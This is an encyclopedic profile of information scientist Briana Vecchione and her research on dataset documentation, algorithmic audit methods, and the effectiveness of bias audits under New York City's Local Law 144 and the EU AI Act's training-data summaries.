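# Briana Vecchione: research on algorithmic auditing and AI accountability

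## Training at Cornell and the move to Data & Society

Briana Vecchione is an information scientist who studies how people can examine automated systems from the outside, and whether anyone is held accountable for what they find. She earned her doctorate at Cornell University and is a technical researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, a nonprofit in New York that studies the social effects of technology. She has worked on a standard form for describing datasets, on audits of algorithms and the laws that require them, and more recently on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Much of this work deals with the problem that people whom a system treats badly may gain nothing from an inspection, whether the company chooses to allow it or a law requires it.

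An algorithmic audit examines how an automated system behaves and whom it affects, and is often done by people who did not build the system. Outside auditors can rarely read the code, so they feed the system their own inputs and compare the outputs. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later one of Vecchione's regular co-authors, and Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, used this method to test commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They ran a set of portraits through each product and counted the errors separately by gender and skin tone. Amazon's system misclassified about 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Raji, then an undergraduate, shared a best-paper award for the work, according to The Varsity's *U of T undergraduate co-wins prestigious research award at AIES Conference*.

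Accountability means that those responsible for a system must answer for its effects and face consequences, which finding an error rate does not ensure. In 2007, the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens described it as a process in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, the forum can question them and pass judgment, and consequences can follow. Raji and Buolamwini had little more than publicity. Publicity can work, since three companies from an earlier audit had already improved their products by 2019, but Amazon disputed the test. Auditors also lack a common method, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out in *Working it out*, and this makes it easier for a company to dispute a result it dislikes.

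Vecchione's recent work concerns a different kind of system, the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to produce language. ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. An LLM learns by predicting the next word or word fragment across a very large body of writing, and its developers then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant would. An auditor can check each of a face classifier's answers against a label, but has no such label for a conversation about grief, which may run for months.

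### Pace University and Microsoft

Vecchione studied computer science at Pace University in Manhattan. Microsoft Research's *Data Science Summer School* page lists her in its earliest group of students, as a "rising CS Junior" with a background in web, game and app design. She was also developing educational applications for use in Senegal, and expected to earn a PhD and work on technology for developing regions.

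That first class met in 2014, which Kaiser gives as the program's launch year in *Summer school data science research could trigger real world changes*. Microsoft set up the program to bring more women, minorities, people with disabilities and students from poorer colleges into computer science. By 2016 it was an intensive eight-week course that ended in original research on real data. In *Modeling NYC Subway Flow and School Districts’ Effect on Housing Value*, Stempeck recalls that the first students studied racial profiling in New York and how to run the city's bike-share system better. Vecchione's group worked on bike-share, analyzing the flow of bikes through the network and writing algorithms to reduce congestion. This optimization problem was far from her later subject, but Vecchione (2025), urging undergraduates to apply, wrote on social media that the program "fundamentally changed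 the course of my career."

After graduating she joined Microsoft's New York office as a fellow in civic technology, which is software for public services, local government and the people who deal with them. Microsoft has an August 2016 post by her under that title. According to Microsoft's *Fellow Profile*, she first worked mainly on Civic Graph, an open, crowdsourced record of the civic technology field, building an analytics dashboard and reworking the code. She also tested Microsoft's translation software for use in summer classes and in the offices where New Yorkers apply for the city's identity card.

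The project she liked best was BoardStat, a set of dashboards built on data from 311, the line New Yorkers call with complaints and service requests. The dashboards were for community boards, the neighborhood bodies that advise the city on local matters. The Manhattan Borough President's office and BetaNYC, a civic technology nonprofit, brought Microsoft research into what the boards needed, and Vecchione's job was to turn it into a working tool. *What's Next After Microsoft* (Vecchione, 2017) describes regular meetings with board members to find out how they would use it. BoardStat let local representatives see for themselves what residents were asking of the city, and though it wasn't an audit, it is probably the part of her early work closest to her later research on auditing.

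In the same interview she said the fellowship "made me realize how necessary it is to focus on fairness and accountability". She planned to pursue a PhD and put her effort into the FATML (fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning) community. FATML began in 2014 as a small workshop and grew into a standalone conference, now called ACM FAccT, where computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists publish.

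### The doctorate

Solon Barocas, one of the two founders of that workshop, and Karen Levy became her advisers at Cornell. Both are in the information science department, which includes people from computing, law and the social sciences.

Barocas works at Cornell and at Microsoft Research in New York, and studies the ethics and policy of machine learning. His best-known article, "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016), written with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, explains how a system can disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it. If past managers marked down women, a model trained on their ratings will give women lower scores too. Barocas and Selbst argued that American discrimination law would have trouble addressing such cases.

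Levy is a sociologist and lawyer who studies surveillance, especially at work. Her book *Data Driven* (2022) follows American truck drivers after a federal rule put electronic monitors in their cabs to enforce limits on driving hours. The monitors let employers watch drivers much more closely but did not change the pay system that pushes them to drive tired. A student with such an adviser learns to ask what else happens when people have to live with a technical fix.

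By 2020 Vecchione held a Facebook fellowship, a year after a Google Women Techmakers scholarship. Facebook Research described her work as using "causal, statistical, and other computational methods" to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination, often in public policy. Causal methods test whether a decision would have changed if, for example, the person's race had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In 2021 she and her two advisers published a paper on what algorithmic auditors could learn from the history of field experiments on discrimination. She was also one of seven authors of a proposal for documenting datasets, which first appeared in March 2018. Another was Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, whom Vecchione had named as a researcher she admired when she started the civic technology fellowship.

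In 2020 Zahra Nazari, Vecchione and five co-authors published *Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* at SIGIR, the main conference on search and recommendation. The paper, a study of Spotify users, differs in subject from Vecchione's other publications from her Cornell years. It addresses what engineers call the cold-start problem: recommenders normally rely on what a person has already played, and someone who has never opened a podcast has no podcast history to use. The team instead inferred tastes in podcasts from tastes in music. They compared two techniques for doing so across a catalog of more than 200,000 podcasts, first on past data and then with live users, and reported increases in listening of up to 50%.

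This is ordinary industrial research that measures success by consumption, which is also what the company wants. Still, the paper examines how far the music data biased the recommendations. This is a reasonable concern because musical taste correlates with age, sex and background, so a system that infers podcast preferences from a playlist may end up sorting people by those traits without seeing them, much as Barocas and Selbst had described for hiring.

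### Data & Society

Vecchione completed a PhD in information science, and by January 2024 she listed Data & Society as her affiliation. Its founder, danah boyd, is a Microsoft researcher who studies technology and society, and was another of the role models Vecchione had picked at the start of her fellowship. The institute's staff do interviews, fieldwork and policy analysis, and write for legislators and the public as well as for academic journals.

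She works in the AI on the Ground program, which studies AI systems where organizations and ordinary people use them. Data & Society describes her research there as "sociotechnical auditing", meaning audits that examine the people and institutions around a system as well as its outputs, and says her recent focus is LLMs in social and emotional support. Facebook's 2020 description of her work was entirely about computation, while the current one is mostly about how people interpret and act on what a chatbot tells them. Her listed work still includes measurement, through evaluation design and tools for auditors.

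She is also an institutional partner of ARIA, the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, at Brown University. ARIA brings computer scientists together with researchers in other fields to develop AI assistants that people can trust, and mental health is one of its main focuses. According to Data & Society, Vecchione leads participatory and empirical research there on AI care and support. In participatory research, the people being studied help choose the research questions. Vecchione also edited *Algorithms and the Occult*, a collection of essays published in October 2025, with Tamara Kneese and Jeffrey Moro.

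Her biography also mentions her team's Best Paper Award at FAccT but does not name the paper. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two FAccT papers under her name up to July 2024. Both appeared in June 2024 and are about New York City's law on hiring software.

### Co-authors

Vecchione nearly always publishes in teams, and three of them recur.

The first group studied the state of auditing as a whole. Raji had moved from work on facial recognition to writing about how audits work as institutions, particularly who gets access to a system and who has to respond to the results. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, is known for examining the huge image collections used to train AI. In 2020 she and Vinay Prabhu found racist and misogynistic labels in one of the most popular collections, and MIT withdrew it. Ryan Steed trained at Carnegie Mellon University and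 has measured social bias in image models. Victor Ojewale is a computer scientist at Brown. Vecchione wrote two papers with Raji, Birhane, Steed and Ojewale in early 2024, one on what audits achieve and one on the tools that auditors have.

A second group studied the New York hiring law in two papers. Jacob Metcalf, a colleague at Data & Society who has led AI on the Ground, worked on both. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined the audit regime that the law created. Lara Groves and her co-author Andrew Strait were at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI policy. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined compliance by employers. Lucas Wright and J. Nathan Matias were at Cornell, where Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab to study technology companies together with the public. Students in a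 Cornell course served as investigators and are listed collectively among the authors.

Her colleagues in the chatbot research have backgrounds further from computing. Ranjit Singh, of Data & Society, trained in science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology take shape in society. He has written about India's biometric identity system and the people it fails to register properly. Livia Garofalo is a medical anthropologist at the same institute. The two and Vecchione set out to interview people who use chatbots for their mental health.

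### Funding

At nearly every stage of her career, Vecchione has received money from the industry she studies. Microsoft trained her and then employed her, and Google and Facebook supported her as a doctoral student. Data & Society lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the supporters of her research, along with the National Science Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and a technology ethics lab that the University of Notre Dame runs with IBM. It doesn't say how much each funder gave or which studies they paid for, so outsiders can't compare a study's findings with its funding.

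This is common in her field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding sources they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They compared the practice with the tobacco industry's support for health research. The comparison may be unfair to individuals, and it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. Their better point is that a company can influence research without changing any conclusions, by funding people who ask how to improve its products rather than whether it should sell them.

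How much this matters for Vecchione depends on the study. The New York law regulates employers and employment agencies, so it affects her funders mostly indirectly, although Microsoft owns LinkedIn, which sells recruiting tools. Her funders' interest in chatbots is direct, because Google and Meta run them, and Microsoft sells one and is a major investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

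## Documenting datasets and learning from discrimination audits

Machine learning models learn from datasets, and in 2018 the people who made those datasets had no standard way to describe them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the datasheet, a standard document that records why and how someone made a dataset and what others should use it for. Vecchione is the third of seven authors and did much of her work on it while at Microsoft. The final version appeared in 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that reaches computer scientists of all kinds.

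The name "datasheet" comes from electronics, where a component such as a capacitor has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so an engineer can tell whether it suits a circuit. Developers who downloaded a dataset often had nothing comparable. Their model could fail on people who differed from those in the data, and they might never find out why. The risk is greater when the developer is new to machine learning or to the field where the model will be used.

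Datasheets are for both the creators and the users of a dataset. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, when a question about consent, for example, could still change their plans. The questions fall into seven groups, and *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper on automating dataset documentation, puts their number at 57. The table shows how a company might answer a few of them for an invented hiring dataset.

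| Group | What the questions cover | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, creators and funders | A logistics company built the dataset to train software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. |
| Composition | Contents, size, errors, gaps, subgroups and sensitive information | It holds 48,000 applications from 2015 to 2019, each with a recruiter's rating from 1 to 5. Men sent 71% of them. |
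| Collection process | Sources, dates, methods, notice and consent | The data came from the company's job site. Nobody told applicants that it would train software. |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | Changes to the raw data | Staff deleted names and photographs but left schools and hobbies. They kept the original files. |
| Uses | Past uses, possible uses and tasks to avoid | Researchers can use it to study how recruiters rate people. Nobody should use it to predict job performance. |
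| Distribution | Recipients, licenses and legal limits | Two software suppliers have copies, under a contract that bars resale. |
| Maintenance | Contacts, corrections, updates and deletion | The personnel department corrects errors and deletes records after ten years. |

A developer who read these entries would know that the software will learn to predict recruiters' opinions, which may be a poor guide to who does the job well. The entry on preprocessing is also a reason for caution, because deleting names doesn't hide an applicant's gender. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that, Reuters reported, marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain".

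The authors tested their questions on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the authors spread them through the other sections. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking directly whether creators had complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. The last change probably makes companies more willing to fill in a datasheet, but it leaves readers to work out whether anyone broke the law.

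### What a datasheet cannot do

A reader without the data can't verify a datasheet's answers, so they couldn't tell if the logistics company had misreported the share of men. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Creators also can't foresee every misuse, or report the racial makeup of people whose race they never recorded, which is a common problem with material scraped from the web. Answering the questions takes time and may expose a company to legal risk, so the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to write little.

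Careful documentation can also mislead. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines XTREMESPEECH, a collection of extreme speech from four countries whose documentation is otherwise exemplary. Agreement on the labels in the Kenyan part had a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The documentation described the collection as a whole, so readers could not see this problem in the Kenyan data.

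By 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets in their product teams, and Google researchers had adapted the idea into model cards, which describe trained models. *CroissantMiner* reports that more than 700,000 datasets now have metadata in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires Croissant metadata for dataset submissions. Yet an analysis of NeurIPS submissions found that only 40% of the dataset papers addressed ethical concerns. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the conference's rules still emphasize describing data over judging its quality.

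Automation may fix some of the gaps, but Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to stop and think. Software can count the records in a file, but it can't make the logistics company reconsider using applications without telling the applicants.

### Training data under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union has required companies that release general-purpose AI models, such as the LLMs behind ChatGPT, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to exercise their rights. The official template covers the model and its provider, the sources of the data, and steps such as removing illegal content. It has no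 section on what the data is suitable for, which is the main thing a datasheet is meant to explain.

At first, the largest companies published no summaries of their training content that outsiders could find. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it trained the model on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

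The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That week, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) described summaries that were hard to find and vague. The template includes a question about which websites a company's crawlers visited, but no company had named them. Vecchione's co-author Abeba Birhane founded the lab.

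By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries, with at least one from each of the six companies. Another 46 models still lacked one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the Swiss public project Apertus got an A and an A+. The grades are stricter than the law because the lab treats optional fields as mandatory, so a D+ doesn't prove a violation. The prospect of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries, but not very informative ones.

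### How an audit study works

Datasheets and training summaries depend on the honesty of the people who write them, but an audit study doesn't need the cooperation of whoever it examines. In this type of field experiment, researchers send out matched applicants or applications that differ in one trait, such as race, and compare how employers or landlords respond. Social scientists call it a correspondence study when the researchers send documents rather than people.

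The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* The two economists answered more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and gave one of each pair a name that most people would take for a Black person's. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Because they assigned the names at random, a consistent difference in callbacks had to come from the names.

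Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 applications to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15. A White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Better credentials also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

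Vecchione discussed this experiment in a 2021 paper with her two advisers, Barocas and Levy. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* wrongly states that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to get a callback. The White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, so the Black-sounding names got about a third fewer (6.45 divided by 9.65 is 0.67). The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, which concerns what researchers gained and lost by adopting this kind of experiment.

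### From civil rights groups to résumés

*AI Auditing*, by Head and Metaxa, also notes that activists in the 1940s were testing whether housing providers treated people equally. American law did not yet protect civil rights, so civic groups had to rely on persuasion, and they worked with researchers to gather the evidence they needed. Sometimes they met afterward with the people they had tested to discuss the results. In community self-surveys, residents organized the research and collected the data themselves, with training from academics. The organizers thought people would be more likely to trust and act on findings they had gathered themselves.

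After Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, audit studies became a way to enforce the law. In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large in-person studies, which community groups and local researchers carried out together. The studies showed how common discrimination against Black renters and buyers was across the country and influenced federal policy.

Academics then moved away from such partnerships. The work was expensive and did little for a researcher's career, and journals came to expect more sophisticated statistics. By the 2000s many people also applied for jobs and homes online, so a few researchers with a stack of résumés could run a bigger and better-controlled study than a team of trained testers, and they no longer needed anyone from the communities concerned. Vecchione and colleagues take much of this history from the social psychologist Frances Cherry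 and the economist Marc Bendick, who thought that the pursuit of rigor had reduced the method's social value.

Algorithmic auditing could easily go the same way. Auditors can write programs that pose as users and send a system thousands of controlled inputs, which is even cheaper than mailing résumés. They may never meet anyone the system has turned down. Vecchione and her co-authors therefore examine four tensions in the older method, focusing on discrimination audits.

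### The four tensions

Audit studies usually capture one moment in a longer process. One review covered more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer, although the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An algorithm can likewise produce a balanced shortlist from which a manager picks only White candidates. The authors recommend auditing the whole process, under the conditions in which people use the system. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have set the confidence threshold at 99%. The ACLU had left it at the default of 80%, as many customers presumably would.

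Experimental control is harder to get right. Changing only the name on a résumé can show disparate treatment, the legal term for decisions that take race itself into account. Many hiring algorithms never receive an applicant's race, so auditors mostly look for disparate impact, where groups fare differently even though the system uses apparently neutral information. The company can then reply that the groups differed in experience or education. But race in America is connected to much else in a person's life, so an experiment that holds all of that equal leaves out part of what it means to be Black.

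Without strict control, the result also depends on whose data the auditors use. The consultancy ORCAA reported no bias in a hiring assessment sold by HireVue but gave no details of the dataset behind that finding. Vecchione and her co-authors want auditors to disclose much more about their data, and a datasheet would be a natural way to do that.

The third tension is over the kind of knowledge an audit produces. In many modern studies each employer receives only one application, so researchers can estimate discrimination across a labor market but can't identify which employers discriminated. Cherry and Bendick called this "villainy without villains". People looking for a home often care more about which landlord turned them away than about discrimination across the market. Algorithmic audits have an advantage here because they usually test a particular product. Vecchione and her coauthors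 also recommend combining statistics with individual stories, as Joy Buolamwini did when she described how face recognition software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

The last tension concerns who takes part in audits. People can request their own records under European data protection law and donate them to researchers. Companies can also pay users who report bias, as they already do for security flaws. Sometimes users act on their own, as when they posted pictures showing that Twitter's automatic cropping favored White faces, a bias the company's internal audit had not prevented. Twitter said it would revisit the algorithm and give users more control over how their images appeared.

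### Credibility and rigor

Working closely with activists may make an audit easier to dismiss. A tenants' group that helps design a test of landlords probably expects to find discrimination, and the volunteers who carry it out may too. Bertrand and Mullainathan raise this problem with in-person studies, where testers know what the study is for and, since they don't need the job, may let their beliefs affect how they behave in an interview. They used paper résumés partly to avoid this.

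Complaints from the public can also turn out to be wrong, or at least impossible to prove. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets. Many others reported similar cases. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple.

Vecchione and colleagues concede that the Apple case had no systematic sampling or experimental control, and that community audits in general may be less rigorous and rely on less well-trained volunteers. To address this, they propose that communities point out where something seems wrong and researchers then test it systematically. They also suggest borrowing methods from citizen science, where volunteers collect data for researchers, to reduce sampling bias and improve data quality. They say more central control would also help but would probably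 reduce participants' role.

This answers the concern about rigor well, and it works better for software than it would have for housing. A program can send the inputs and other people can often repeat the test, so a volunteer's expectations matter less. It answers the concern about credibility less completely, since activists would still influence which systems get tested and what counts as unfair. Those choices wouldn't be neutral without activists, either. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, call the scope of an audit "contestable, negotiable, and political", and a company that hires its own auditor also has a stake in that scope.

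The claim that community involvement makes reform more likely is the weaker part of the argument. The housing audits of the 1970s influenced policy, but they were also supported by federal money and a new law, so we can't tell from the history alone how much the partnerships contributed. Researchers without a community partner have sometimes prompted changes too, as when companies improved their face classifiers after an academic audit. Even if participation has little effect on how companies respond, it may still be worth having because it lets people who live with a system decide what to ask about it.

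## Whether AI audits hold anyone to account

Vecchione's four 2024 papers on auditing and New York City's hiring law examine whether auditing a system holds those responsible for it to account. She is the third or fourth author of each.

### Audits that had consequences

In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences. They also selected organizations in journalism, civil society, government, law and consulting, and looked for evidence of what changed after those organizations' audits.

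Most of the academic papers only reported findings. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias, only 14% mentioned accountability, and few papers recommended any particular change. Journalists' work had the most concrete results. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads. Civil society groups often got results in court. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities. Britain's data protection regulator, which can impose penalties itself, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

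The audits that led to changes usually named a specific target and said what it should do. Someone, often a lawyer, regulator or campaign group, also kept working on the case after the results came out. Birhane and colleagues concluded that these choices mattered more than how well the auditors ran the tests or whether they ran them before or after a system's release.

It also mattered whom the auditor worked for. Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit that often represents content moderators and warehouse workers, helped overturn an algorithm that set students' A-level grades. Luminos.Law, which advises companies, markets its work as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what it has changed. HireVue commissioned the ORCAA audit of its hiring assessment and set the scope. It didn't announce that it would drop facial analysis until a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.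 *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses the paper's warning about audit-washing, where a powerful organization uses an audit to appear accountable when it isn't.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the academic studies came from a broad search, while the other cases came from organizations that are well known partly because their investigations had effects. A broad search of newspaper archives would probably turn up many investigations that changed nothing. The paper is therefore better evidence of how an audit can succeed than of how often journalists or litigators succeed.

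### Audit tooling

Audit tooling is the software, data and other resources that auditors use. To find out what was missing, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organizations and sorted 390 tools by the stage of an audit they serve. Some tools serve several stages, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 390. The paper, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, appeared in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers.

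| Stage | What the tools are for | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms to investigate | AI Incident Database | 43 |
| Standards | Deciding what to hold a system to | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Getting access that the system's owner controls | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence independently | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 42 |
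| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining what a system does | IBM's AI Fairness 360 | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | Google's Facets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organizing a response | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 13 |

The two stages after the evaluation, when the audits in the earlier paper had their effect, are among those with the fewest tools. But the number for audit communication probably makes the gap look larger than it is, because auditors can present results with ordinary charting software, which nobody would list as an audit tool. The number for standards is inflated, since 75 of the 184 are statements of principles and similar documents, which are easy to write. The search was also in English and ended in September 2023. For the work after an evaluation, interviewees named obstacles that no tool would remove, particularly a lack of money.

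Access to data came up most often in the interviews. Companies had built three-quarters of the transparency tools, and they decide who may use them. One auditor complained that companies usually give access to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Collecting data independently carries legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its ads with data that users had donated, and some auditors feared prosecution under the American anti-hacking law. A journalist said an exemption from that law would help more than the platform access the EU was promising, because companies had always found ways to make such access useless.

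### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

A law can require an audit that a company would otherwise refuse. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use these tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs attached to a city office. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

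The summary must compare the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 men and 40 women to the next round. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.60, or 0.67.

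Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In this example, the women's ratio would reach 0.8 if the software passed 48 of them. When software only scores applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a problem, because a tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still give most of its highest scores to men.

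Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the software, and neither the employer nor the vendor has to fix anything. The law's fines, $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify. Federal discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant or a regulator could use the published ratio against the employer.

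Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision in which the employer uses it. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy had found the same gap in older studies of hiring discrimination.

### What auditors said about the law

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts between July and December 2023, the law's first six months. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think the law worked well. Groves and colleagues conclude that it failed to create an effective auditing regime.

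The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems, and two certified audits. The law requires an auditor to have no financial stake in the tool or the employer but sets no professional standards. Several auditors already had relationships with the companies they audited. One said that working closely with clients improved their data, which improved the audit. Others thought that auditors should not advise the companies they audit. American law applies this principle to some services by financial auditors.

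Auditors often struggled to get data because the law puts the duty on employers, while vendors usually hold the information. One auditor described being "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get data, and others ran into nondisclosure agreements. Some employers had no demographic records. One had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. Auditors also reported that people were still guessing race and gender from names, although the rules forbid this. One auditor said there was so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

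These views come mostly from people who sell audits or related services and would gain customers if the law covered more employers, so their complaint that its scope is too narrow is somewhat less convincing. They had less to gain from admitting that results are easy to manipulate, which makes that admission more credible. But the public record supports part of the complaint about scope. Groves and colleagues read 46 comments on the draft rules and found that civil society groups had often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist" from the definition of a covered tool, warning that employers would use the phrase to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did.

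### Null compliance

Under the final rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a manager gives a score, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that the law doesn't apply.

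Wright and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure compliance in the fall of 2023. They had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students looked at company websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a job seeker might. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices; 11 employers had both.

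The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing disclosure means that an employer broke the law or that the law did not apply. An employer with no audit online may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has hidden or chosen not to publish. The students would have missed some notices because employers can send them privately and the students didn't submit applications.

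This makes the 5% posting rate hard to interpret. If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, and if it covered 200, they would mean 9%. The law may well not have applied to many of them. At the time, 124 had no job openings in New York, although the rate was still 5% among the 267 that had some. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply.

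The low rate of posted audits may reflect employers outside the law, as the paper itself notes. But the firms' replies don't establish how many were outside it, because each firm was judging its own case. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Auditors also told the researchers that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them.

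Employers have a financial reason to do this. A single violation costs at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination suit based on a published audit could cost much more. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. In the 13 distinct reports that remained, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected employers were mostly publishing good results but could not prove it.

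The notices and audits were little use to applicants even when they existed. The students often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and none of the reports explained its numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, which had worked on the study and sent the emails to employers, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find the disclosures or use them.

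### The audits published by late 2024

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found more bad results in *Auditing the Audits*. They gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with nine ratios out of 386, because an audit contains many ratios and counts if even one is low. Still, many employers and vendors evidently publish unflattering numbers, so fear of lawsuits can't be stopping all of them. The low ratios all came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than men with women overall.

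The published ratios are also less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also had 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.56. If it selected all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic makeup as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

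Readers can learn almost nothing about the tool in use from some of the audits. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors also differed on the basic formula. More than half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

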